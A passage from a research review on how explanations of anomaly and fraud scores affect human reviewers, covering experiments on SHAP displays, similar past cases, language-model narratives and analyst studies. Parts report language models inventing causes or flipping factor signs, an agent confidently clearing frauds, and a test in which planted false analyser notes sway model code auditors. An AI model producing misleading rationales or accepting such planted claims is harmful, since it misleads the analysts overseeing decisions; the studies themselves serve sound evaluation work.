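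The display also had a serious weakness. Evidence on several options helps people notice when a model does not clearly favour one, but it cannot reveal when a model is confidently wrong. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and strong evidence counted against "high", although "high" was correct. Every participant who explained a choice for that house had followed the evidence.

A test closer to ordinary breakdowns found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people to estimate the probability that each of four Germans earned more than the median income. Some participants saw SHAP contributions from a supervised model, sorted into evidence for and against a high income. The Brier score below is the average squared gap between a person's estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would give 0.25.

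| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Prediction only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Prediction and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance. Evidence also added 10 to 16 seconds, which could not be due to chance. Only 63% of the people who had to request the evidence did so for every case. With four cases per person, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

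A likely reason for the different results is that Kornowicz's display only rearranged the usual bars. A factor that counts for a high income counts equally against a low one, so sorting the bars into two columns adds no information. In the house experiment, the age of the building could count for "medium" against the other two prices and also have a separate weight for "high". A login breakdown already has a negative bar for the familiar device, but it lacks evidence about a competing cause.

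Designers can also tell reviewers what would have changed the output, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Cau and Spano tested this on 288 people who decided on eight loan applications with help from a supervised model. Counterfactuals improved accuracy and factor-based explanations did not, although people found counterfactuals harder to understand. People also relied more on the AI when it was right, which is different from catching its errors. Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals was close to zero, so the result needs to be replicated.

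### Similar past alerts

A breakdown does not show whether earlier alerts with the same factors turned out to be real. After SHAP breakdowns failed to help students judge alerts, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tried showing past cases as well, in *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*. Their software plots the cases most similar to the alert as dots around it. More similar cases appear closer to the alert, and colour shows the outcome. An analyst who sees mostly false alarms nearby has a reason to doubt the alert.

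Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 may match in every other respect, but a model that splits payments at $10,000 may treat them very differently. Weerts and colleagues therefore also measured similarity by SHAP contributions, which groups cases that received their scores for similar reasons, even if their original values differ.

They tested the idea with simulated analysts on four datasets, one of which came from a large Dutch bank's fraud detection. The simulated analyst gave closer cases more weight:

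confidence that the alert is real = Σ (outcome ÷ distance) ÷ Σ (1 ÷ distance)

The outcome is 1 for a real case and 0 for a false alarm. Suppose the nearest cases are a theft at distance 1 and two false alarms at distances 2 and 4. The confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 57%, although only one of the three was a theft.

On three of the four datasets, including the fraud data, this confidence was mostly better than the supervised model's own score at ranking real alerts above false ones. Similarity in SHAP contributions usually worked best. On some datasets, one similar case was not enough, and the simulated analyst typically needed about 20 to beat the model.

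The simulated analyst is a second classifier that predicts each outcome from similar cases. Its success shows that past cases contain useful information beyond the model's score, but it does not show that people can extract that information from a plot of dots. Four of the bank's fraud analysts then tried a dashboard with the score, the SHAP breakdown and the past cases. They rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, but Weerts and colleagues did not measure the analysts' decisions.

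Other experiments suggest that a few familiar-looking cases may make wrong advice more convincing. Cau and Spano describe one on income prediction in which similar examples improved people's accuracy only when the AI was right. In another, on stock trading, people followed a confident but wrong AI more often when shown examples than when shown factor-based explanations.

Anomaly detectors raise two more difficulties. An unusual event has few close neighbours almost by definition, so the nearest past case may still be quite different. Comparing contributions instead of raw values should help, because it can match a first login from Portugal with a first login from Japan. Unsupervised detectors also come without outcomes to display. A team can use its analysts' past verdicts instead, but the dots will then include any alerts they wrongly confirmed. Weerts and colleagues recommend a separate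 colour for unverified outcomes, and suggest marking the age of each case because fraud schemes change.

### Warnings about the explanation itself

A system can warn people when an explanation is poor instead of improving it. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested such warnings with models that answer questions about photos. Like blind users, participants could not see the photo, so they had to use the model's written explanation to judge whether its answer was right.

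The best warning was a score that multiplied two measures. One is the share of the explanation's claims about the photo that a second model can confirm. The other is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer relative to the alternatives. In one example, the model's answer was "noon" for a photo taken in the afternoon, and its explanation mentioned the shadows and a clock. The second model confirmed half the claims, which gives 0.50. The explanation didn't include the time on the clock, so it supported "afternoon" almost as well as "noon", which gives 0.57. The combined score is 0.50 × 0.57 ≈ 0.29.

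On one of the two sets of questions, showing this score raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. People believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. Since both errors fell, people had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than more doubtful in general. But each group had only 30 people. He and colleagues also left out every "unsure" answer, so part of the gain could come from a change in which cases people were willing to judge.

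People did about as well when the same number was labelled as the AI's confidence, and better-calibrated numbers helped more. The score seems to have helped mainly because it was a good estimate of whether the answer was right, so people may not have examined the explanations any more closely.

For a factor breakdown, a measure of how well the factors separate the possible causes would be more useful than a warning about faithfulness, because the VPN login's breakdown can be perfectly faithful and the alert still false. If the factors fit a new VPN as well as a stolen password, the display could show the message "These factors do not distinguish theft from a change of network." This proposal rests on argument, with some indirect support from the apartment experiment, in which a message about an unusual combination of rooms helped people correct a wrong price.

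### Explanations that adapt to trust

The same explanation may help a very sceptical reviewer but harm one who isn't sceptical at all. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested explanations that change with the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. They learned the correct answer after each problem and rated their trust in the AI.

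Doctors gave their own answer first but still made two kinds of error. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had first disagreed with, compared with 8% at other times. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right ones, compared with 40% at other times.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its advice when trust was below 5 out of 10, and reasons why the advice might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this first with simulated advice and then with a language model, Llama 3.1, which 60 laypeople used to answer the science questions. The table covers only cases of low or high trust in which the person initially disagreed with the AI.

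| | Same display throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Accuracy at both kinds of moment | 58% | 68% |

In the earlier experiments, showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and always showing supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not reduce underreliance.

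These results are promising but less secure than they look. The adaptation can change how often people reach low or high trust, so the moments in the two columns may not be comparable. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople each.

The method would be hard to use in an alert queue. Participants learned at once whether the AI had been right, whereas an analyst may find out weeks later or never. Few analysts would rate their trust after each of 109 alerts, and Srinivasan and Thomason's best estimate of trust from behaviour had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. Two analysts might also see opposing reasons for the same alert, which would make their decisions hard to audit.

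### Number, grouping and names of factors

The choice of how many factors to show, and how to group and name them, rests mainly on argument. A short list suits the way people seem to use information. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts about each person, but those helped by the AI mentioned no more than about two on average when describing how they decided. But a short list can leave out the factor that explains an alert. A reasonable compromise is to show the largest contributions and add the rest together as "all other factors", so the bars still sum to the score.

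The used-car experiment indirectly supports the earlier argument for showing the new country and the new provider as a single bar. Participants accepted more advice when two verdicts agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more reliable. The analyst should still be able to expand the bar to see its parts.

Analysts have to translate raw variable names such as "asn_first_seen_user = 1", while "first login through this internet provider" is clear at once. But plain names can go too far by stating a conclusion, such as "impossible travel", instead of a fact, such as "logins from New York and London within an hour", which a VPN might explain. Kornowicz added sentences to the bar charts because people in a trial run had not understood the charts alone. Fixed templates can produce such sentences for a login without having a language model write a narrative.

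### Links to the underlying record

A link from each factor to its source lets the analyst check the factor. The best related evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with an AI verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. Two source documents were one click away on the same screen. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

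| Shown with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

People read the documents far more than designers might expect. Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links in earlier studies, where the links led to outside pages. Part of the difference may come from the task, which gave people five minutes per claim and asked them to evaluate the AI. Still, the result is a good reason to open the login record beside the alert rather than in another program.

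Fewer people opened all the documents when they were given written reasons. The groups differed only slightly in how often they used the AI's verdicts, and those differences could be chance. The reasons therefore saved some reading without clear harm, at least on these claims. The experiment does not show that the documents improved decisions, because everyone had access to them. For alerts, the argument for links depends on the cost-benefit account, in which people check more when checking takes less effort.

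### The login alert redrawn

The original display for the VPN login had a score of 0.80 and four factors. The new version has two screens. The first shows the facts without the score: an employee signed in at 23:10 on a familiar laptop, from a country and through an internet provider that were both new for the account. The analyst chooses "probably innocent", "probably a stolen password" or "cannot tell yet". The second screen then shows the breakdown, with invented details:

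| Compared with this employee's past logins | Contribution | Opens beside the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for any login | 0.10 | – |
| New network connection (country and provider) | +0.55 | Owner of the address |
| Login at 23:10, outside usual hours | +0.20 | Login history |
| Familiar laptop | −0.05 | Device record |
| **Anomaly score** | **0.80** | |

Below it is a table of possible causes:

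| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| New company VPN | Address is on the company's VPN list; 14 colleagues used it today | None found |
| Stolen password | New connection; late hour | Familiar laptop; no new mail-forwarding rule |
| Something else | Not yet checked | Not yet checked |

The breakdown's heading names the reference population, so the analyst knows what "new" and "usual" mean. The single bar for the connection should stop the analyst from counting the VPN twice. The links should make the check shorter, which matters most for real threats that a tired analyst would otherwise dismiss without reading.

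The table of causes should improve discrimination the most, because it contains facts that differ between a real theft and a false alarm. A thief could produce exactly the same bars as a false alarm, but the thief's address would normally be missing from the company's VPN list. The support for this change comes from one experiment on house prices. To use the table, the organisation has to connect the VPN list and mail settings to the alert, and someone has to write down the likely causes in advance. The third row is there because an attack that fits neither of the other rows could otherwise look innocent.

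The new display omits similar past alerts, quality scores and adaptation to analysts' trust. Each would add a signal that could mislead analysts, and none of the experiments on them measured analysts' decisions on alerts. Similar past alerts are the best of the three to trial once a team has enough verified outcomes.

Asking for an initial judgement on a first screen, before a second screen shows the score, should reduce the score's influence, though the mixed results on cognitive forcing make this uncertain. If each initial judgement takes ten seconds, a queue of 109 alerts takes 18 minutes longer, so a team might use the first screen on only a sample. Even a sample would record what analysts thought before they saw the score. Once the team knows which alerts were real, it can count how often analysts changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the second screen, and how often they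 changed a wrong answer to a right one.

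## Tests of explanations written by language models

Some newer systems replace the bar chart of each factor's contribution with a paragraph that a language model writes from the same breakdown. Researchers have tested these paragraphs mostly on supervised risk scores, and have usually measured whether readers like the text rather than whether the text helps them catch more of the system's errors.

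### From a score to a paragraph

The process has three steps. A detector scores the case, an attribution method such as SHAP ranks the factors, and a language model turns the top factors into prose. For the VPN login, it might write:

> This login is suspicious. The employee connected from a new country, through a rare provider and at an unusual hour, which suggests that someone else has the password.

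The paragraph is easier to read than a table, but it leaves out the familiar device, which was the only factor that lowered the score. It also mentions a thief, although no factor records who was at the keyboard. If the model had cited the device as another reason for suspicion, it would have given that factor the wrong sign.

*How good is my story?* (2024) reports that researchers first wanted models only to summarise the numbers, but newer models also use their general knowledge to add context and reasoning. This ability makes the prose readable but also leads models to invent causes.

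In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how often explanations written by language models contradict the factor breakdown. They had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans, using the three factors with the largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Value correct | Sign correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
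| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

Most sign errors (86%) presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini counted it against 37 of 39 employees. For some school pupils, all three factors were favourable, and two of the models invented weaknesses, writing that pupils who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

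The models seem to have assumed that an unfavourable decision must have unfavourable reasons. They would be prone to the same mistake with alerts, because every case in the queue has a high score. Even the best model, which got 98.6% of signs right, would make at least one sign error in about 13% of its paragraphs if errors were independent and each paragraph covered ten factors.

Software can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) started with 100 narratives from a DeepSeek model, about 30 of which contained an error. Another model extracted the value, sign and rank that each narrative gave for every factor, and a simple rule compared them with the SHAP table. After two rewrites, three narratives still had errors. Versions of the system that also revised the prose for flow put factors in the wrong order more often on four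 of the five datasets. This check would miss the thief in the login example, because the SHAP table contains nothing about a thief to compare with the narrative.

### The money-mule system

A money mule is someone whose bank account receives stolen money and passes it on. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A supervised model scores each customer using 280 features, and a language model writes up the ten largest SHAP contributions for a team of three analysts.

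The analysts found the SHAP charts in early versions slow to interpret, partly because they had to know what each feature meant. The written summaries use phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows" instead of "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". The analysts said this helped them form a first hypothesis sooner, but some of the benefit may come simply from translating the feature names.

| Result | Evidence |
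|---|---|
| Analysts confirmed 89% of alerts, up from 61% | Count of live alerts, comparing the new classifier with the old rules |
| Summaries scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness | Independent raters, 20 alerts |
| Reviewing alerts took less mental effort | Analysts' comments |
| Analysts formed a first hypothesis sooner | Analysts' comments, without timings |

At the reported monthly volumes, the number of confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269, and false alarms fell from about 82 to 33. It is unclear how much the summaries contributed to this large improvement, because the classifier changed too. The success rate also counts every alert that an analyst confirms as a success, so it would rise if persuasive summaries led analysts to confirm more false alarms. The classifier's precision of 91% on cases held back from training suggests that most of the improvement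 is real, although some of the labels for those cases also came from analysts' verdicts.

The raters saw summaries of 20 alerts, all for confirmed money mules, so they never rated a summary of a false alarm, where persuasive text could do the most harm. Common errors across the three language models the bank compared included SHAP values up to ten times too large and misread ratios of incoming to outgoing money.

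The language model is prompted for "red flags" that explain the score. It also receives factors that lowered the score but is not prompted for reassuring evidence, so it can easily drop these factors or present them as suspicious. One published summary presents a "relatively low total transaction value" as a sign of mule activity, although Zhang and colleagues report that lower activity consistently reduced the score. Another describes a customer who has "been around" for over 32 years and suggests "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". The 32 years may be the customer's age, which was the classifier's most important feature. Analysts confirmed both customers as mules, so these apparent mistakes did no harm.

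### Surveys of how convincing narratives are

Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of non-experts consider SHAP-based narratives convincing. It comes from *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, in which Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the narratives and asked people online whether each one was a convincing interpretation of a model's decision. Their prompt asked for a plausible, fluent story, so the survey mainly confirms that GPT-4 can write one. Some of the model's decisions were wrong, but readers were judging only the explanations.

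Martens and colleagues also found that people answered questions about a credit model's decisions correctly more often with narratives than with SHAP plots. This is good evidence that prose helps people understand what a model did. But an analyst may understand exactly why the detector flagged an employee and still not know that the employee was travelling.

In one place, Zhang and colleagues credit the 90% figure to *GraphXAIN* (2024), by Cedro and Martens, but that paper reports a different survey. In it, 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners rated explanations of models that analyse networks. They rated narratives 3.8 out of 5 for convincingness and a diagram with factor importances 3.2. Their trust in the prediction was also higher with narratives (3.8 against 3.3), but that difference could be due to chance. When they saw both, their trust was 4.2, significantly higher than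 with the diagram alone.

Other small studies have measured similar opinions. In *LLMs for XAI* (2024), 12 of 20 people preferred narratives to bar charts and four preferred the charts. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (Na, Park and colleagues, 2026), 24 people rated how trustworthy, useful and clear they found explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. None of these surveys tested whether readers could recognise a wrong output, so high ratings could reflect either better judgement or blind trust.

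### An agent that overrules the classifier

A language model can also reach its own verdict and write a rationale for it. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested a language model that could call software tools (an agent) on 60 simulated mobile payments. Half were fraudulent, and a supervised classifier had given all of them intermediate scores (0.2 to 0.8). The agent could look up each payment, its classifier score and the five largest SHAP contributions to that score, the accounts' other transfers, and the most similar past frauds and legitimate payments. It then had to choose "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and explain its choice.

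A simple rule that called every payment with a score of at least 0.5 fraudulent was right in 43 cases (72%), while the agent was right in 39 (65%). The agent disagreed with the rule in eight cases and was wrong in six of them.

In one case, a fraudulent payment of 411,567 units of currency went to an account that had received money from nine senders. The classifier gave the payment a score of 0.68. The agent called that score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious. But it decided the payment was legitimate, because the nearest legitimate example was closer (0.014) than the nearest fraud (0.072).

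The agent gave the same kind of reason in all eight disagreements, so a reader could not have used it to tell the two good decisions from the six bad ones. The comparison may also have been unfair, because legitimate payments outnumber frauds by almost 800 to one in the full data. If the agent searched more legitimate examples than fraudulent ones, the nearest legitimate example would usually be closer, even when the payment was fraudulent.

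The experiment is weaker evidence that the agent decides worse than the classifier. If the agent's changes were equally likely to help and to harm, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur 29% of the time. The result also depends on the share of fraud. All eight changes cleared a payment that the classifier had called fraudulent, but only about 0.18% of similar hard cases in the full data were fraudulent. In 10,000 such payments, the agent would, at the same rates, wrongly clear about 4 of the 18 frauds and correct about 665 false alarms. It would then be more accurate than the classifier, although it would still be three times as likely to clear a fraud as a legitimate payment.

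Sharma describes the coherent rationales as a source of misplaced confidence, but no fraud analysts read them, so their effect on people remains untested. Disagreement between the agent and the classifier may be a more useful warning. Sharma tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a fairly confident classifier. It caught two of the agent's errors and interrupted none of its correct decisions. Sharma devised the rule after seeing the same 60 cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

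### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to explanations presented as a language model's. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer attributed to a language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether people also saw an explanation and three links to sources. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer, much as a written alert gives reasons for suspicion.

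| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The last two columns were again calculated with the signal detection formulas. Discrimination (d′) starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources helped people discriminate, accepting more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw neither.

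Even with sources alone, people accepted two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never opened a link. People who opened one were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% for those who had links but didn't open any. Careful people may have been more likely to open links, so this gap does not measure the benefit of reading the sources. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, where documents opened on the same screen, most people read them.

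Some participants treated the links themselves as a sign of credibility. That did little harm here, because the sources were real and mostly accurate, but it could increase overreliance if a language model attached irrelevant or invented links.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, so Brazil's share was roughly half. People accepted 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, 73% of those with no explanation and 70% of those with contradictory explanations. This suggests that some readers notice contradictions. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the text without making people much more sceptical than they were with no explanation. However, Kim and colleagues did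 not vary the contradictions experimentally, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

### When links make checking worthwhile

A fluent summary can save reading time without shortening the investigation. The analyst still has to find out whether the company has a new VPN, whether the login is shown as four bars or described in a paragraph. The paragraph may also make the alert seem more certain, because it joins separate facts into a single story.

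According to the cost-benefit theory, a convincing narrative could increase overreliance. In the earlier example, a reviewer who thought that 20% of outputs were wrong expected to lose six minutes by accepting one unchecked, so a five-minute check was worthwhile. If the narrative lowers that estimate to 10%, the expected loss falls to three minutes and the reviewer skips the check, even though the alerts are no more accurate. A link that shortens the check to two minutes would make it worthwhile again.

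The link has to lead to evidence that could prove the alert wrong. In the money-mule system, every red flag lists the features behind it, so an analyst can confirm that the summary matches the classifier's input, but not that the customer is a mule. For the login, a link to the company's VPN list could show whether the alert is wrong. The narrative also has to make specific claims that a record can contradict. An analyst can check "signed in from Portugal at 23:10" in seconds, but "activity consistent with a compromised account" is too vague to check.

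These recommendations are based on theory and on experiments with other tasks. No published experiment appears to compare analysts' decisions on true and false alerts when the written summary includes links and when it does not.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model that reviews the alerts may also trust the detector's evidence too readily. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with 11 language-model configurations from four vendors. The models were given notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, and decided whether code was vulnerable to attack.

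The code came in pairs, one version with a known flaw and one with the flaw repaired, so Liu and Gao could plant two kinds of false notes. False assurances claimed that a missing safety check was present, and false alarms claimed that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared both kinds with true notes about the same operations.

One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flaws with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. The detection rate fell by 19 percentage points for two other models. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. The DeepSeek model cleared more of the repaired code with false alarms (79%) than with true notes (67%), apparently because the alarm prompted it to look for the safety check and it found it.

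Some models call almost everything vulnerable, so a false alarm has little room to change their verdicts. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

shift = share of verdicts matching the claim with false notes − share with true notes

Across seven models not used to develop this measure, the average shift was 0.11 for false assurances and −0.06 for false alarms. The gap was 0.16 after rounding (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), which is strong evidence of an asymmetry in this task. The size of the gap varied between models, and at least one model disputed assurances more often than alarms.

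The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore usually recognise a false assurance but often did not check. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so its tendency to dispute alarms was partly general scepticism.

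In an alert queue, a factor that lowers the score works like an assurance. A model that treated it as one might accept "familiar device" without checking whether a thief had copied the device's details. Sharma's agent made a similar mistake when it cleared fraudulent payments because they resembled legitimate ones, although that experiment did not compare true evidence with false evidence.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. When Liu and Gao reworded assurances as claims to verify, detection under false assurances rose from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, which could be chance. Checking every claim in a separate request and then showing the auditor which ones the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised the auditor's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002) and did not change its accuracy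 with true notes. A second model's gain, from 78% to 84%, was not significant.

This check is possible because the code contains the evidence needed to test the analyser's claims. A language model would need the device record and the company's VPN list to check a login alert in the same way, because the breakdown contains neither.

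## Surveys, interviews and observation of analysts at work

Liu and Gao could freely give language models false notes, but researchers can rarely do this to people who handle live alerts. Instead, they mostly ask analysts what would help them, or watch them work. Both methods show how explanations fit into real jobs, but hardly any of this research compares analysts who see factor contributions with analysts who don't.

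### What security analysts say they want

Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Perspective*, surveyed security analysts, incident responders and security engineers about alerts from AI-based tools. The features respondents valued most included confidence scores, factor contributions and attack attribution, which links an alert to a known attacker, technique or past incident. Most had not adopted tools that offer such explanations, and many had little or no experience with SHAP or LIME. They cited a lack of awareness, poor integration with existing tools, and the apparent complexity of the methods as reasons.

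The survey received 236 responses, some of them written with generative AI. Three graduate researchers reviewed the responses and kept only those they judged to be written by people. Rastogi and colleagues do not report how many responses were left or what share of respondents wanted each feature, so their finding of "high interest" in factor contributions could describe nearly everyone or a large minority.

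Even a precise figure would be weak evidence that factor contributions improve decisions. Most respondents were judging something they had not used at work, and asking for another feature in a survey is easy, whereas reading it on every alert takes time. Respondents preferred charts to long text when they looked at two mock dashboards, but the analysts who used the money-mule system found SHAP charts slow to interpret. People can also like an explanation that does not help them. In the experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts became more confident but did not make better decisions.

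### Ten interviews in Norway

For *Towards XAI in the SOC*, Eriksson and Grov (2022) interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one security operations centre. They showed each person two alerts, both for an attack in which an intruder scans a network for openings. A hand-written rule had raised the first alert because one address sent more than 50 packets in a second. A supervised neural network had raised the second because it gave the traffic a risk score above 0.5. Participants saw the second alert without an explanation, with a LIME explanation and with a SHAP explanation. Each explanation came with a table of the three most important features.

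Participants found the rule-based alert easy to understand, unsurprisingly, since most were used to such alerts. They thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge, and as a group they didn't think either kind was faster to analyse. One participant disagreed, saying that SHAP and LIME pointed to features "I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work. Nobody timed the participants, so this is only an impression.

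An unfamiliar factor may be a real discovery or a quirk of the training data. One row of the SHAP table assigned a contribution of 0.14 to a "time to live" (the limit on how many routers a packet can pass through) of 254. If the attacks in the training data all came from one test machine, a value of 254 might identify that machine rather than an attack. An analyst who had never thought to check the time to live would have trouble telling the difference.

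Eriksson and Grov had planned to hide the details of the model from analysts, but many participants wanted to understand how it worked in general, not only why it raised a particular alert. Participants also asked for information that factor contributions don't include, such as what each part of the network is for and how accurate the model had been in the past.

### Experts who approved of conflicting explanations

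In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) built two dashboards for the Dutch insurer Achmea. The company had trained a supervised model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, 129 of which it had labelled as fraudulent. One dashboard listed each feature's contribution to the score and plotted how the score would change with the feature's value. The other showed simple rules that approximated the model's behaviour for an individual case.

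Five fraud experts gave very positive feedback and preferred the rules. The three methods behind the dashboards identified different features as most important, but neither the fraud experts nor the insurer's data scientists questioned this, "even when provoked". The experts also mistook the explanations for causes, although the model had learned only correlations.

All three explanations could have been correct, but anyone checking them carefully should at least have asked why they differed. Since the experts accepted conflicting explanations, a designer could not use their approval to choose among them. Collaris and colleagues also write that the dashboards dramatically sped up the search for fraud, but they report no timings. They also did not test whether the experts would have accepted a wrong score.

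### Six analysts linking crimes

Observation can show whether analysts look at factor contributions. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) studied a tool for the UK's National Crime Agency, where specialists try to identify sexual offences by strangers that were committed by the same person. The analyst chooses one crime, and the tool ranks others by the estimated probability that they had the same offender. The score is supervised because the models learned from real crime data.

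Each row shows five factors as coloured cells: similarity of the offender's behaviour, distance, time between the crimes, difference in time of day, and difference in the victims' ages. A stronger colour means a larger contribution to the score. Analysts can also open a "behavioural matrix", a table of what the offender did in each crime. The matrix does not depend on the model's predictions, and it resembles the tables that analysts used to make by hand.

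Six analysts worked through real crime series in 16 sessions, most lasting 75 to 120 minutes. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the main screen. They looked most often at each crime's reference number, which they needed to find the case in other databases. Distance and behavioural similarity came next, and the other three factors received less attention. Analysts kept looking at the distance and behavioural similarity columns further down the list, where they had stopped reading the probabilities.

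Woodhams and colleagues conclude that the display supports transparency and informed use of the predictions. The eye-tracking recordings are good evidence that analysts noticed the factors, but weaker evidence that they used them to judge the model. These analysts also examine distance and behavioural similarity when they have no model, so they may have read the cells as facts about the crimes instead of reasons for a score. Eye tracking cannot show which way they read them.

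The software also recorded how often analysts opened the behavioural matrix. The table adds up the published figures for each analyst.

| Analyst | Sessions | Times opened | Total minutes open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63 | 44 |
| 2 | 3 | 61 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 73 | 227 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 47 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 56 | 200 |

Five of the six analysts opened the matrix often, usually to compare a single crime with the one they had started from. This fits the conclusion that analysts checked the predictions against other evidence. But two analysts account for 77% of the total time the matrix was open, and the fourth almost stopped using it, opening it once in each of the last two sessions for less than 20 seconds. That analyst may have come to trust the ranking, or may have preferred to check crimes in the other databases, which the software did not track. The time the matrix was open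 is also only a rough measure of time spent reading it, because the sixth analyst had it open for 129 minutes in one session, longer than most sessions lasted.

In questionnaires, analysts rated the tool easy to learn and use but disagreed about whether it was useful, particularly whether it made them more productive. Very few people praised the factor display. One participant liked having the factors side by side, and one said the colours drew attention to key information. One asked to remove factors that seemed irrelevant to a case, although the score would still depend on them.

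During the study, participants pointed out that a separate chart comparing the crimes on the five factors contained wrong data, and Woodhams and colleagues discarded the results for that chart. This is encouraging because it shows that analysts can catch an error in an explanation when they know the subject well. However, Woodhams and colleagues do not report how many participants noticed the error or how long it took them.

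The study does not show whether the factors improved decisions. Every list of 20 crimes contained at least one from the same series, but Woodhams and colleagues do not report how often analysts found it. Every session displayed the factors, so there is no way to tell whether they prompted analysts to check the behavioural evidence, discouraged them from checking more, or made no difference. These analysts already compared crimes by behaviour before they had the tool, so they might have done the same with only a score.

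### Right decisions without the right reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested 12 analysts at a European security operations centre on six real alarms from their own network. Using their normal software, without AI, the analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was a real threat and to write down why. Fixed rules had raised the alarms, so the screen showed no anomaly scores or factor contributions, and the explanations studied were the analysts' own.

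| Alarm | Correct verdict | Right decisions (of 12) | Right decision and right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | Real threat | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connection check | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script | Real threat | 10 | 4 |

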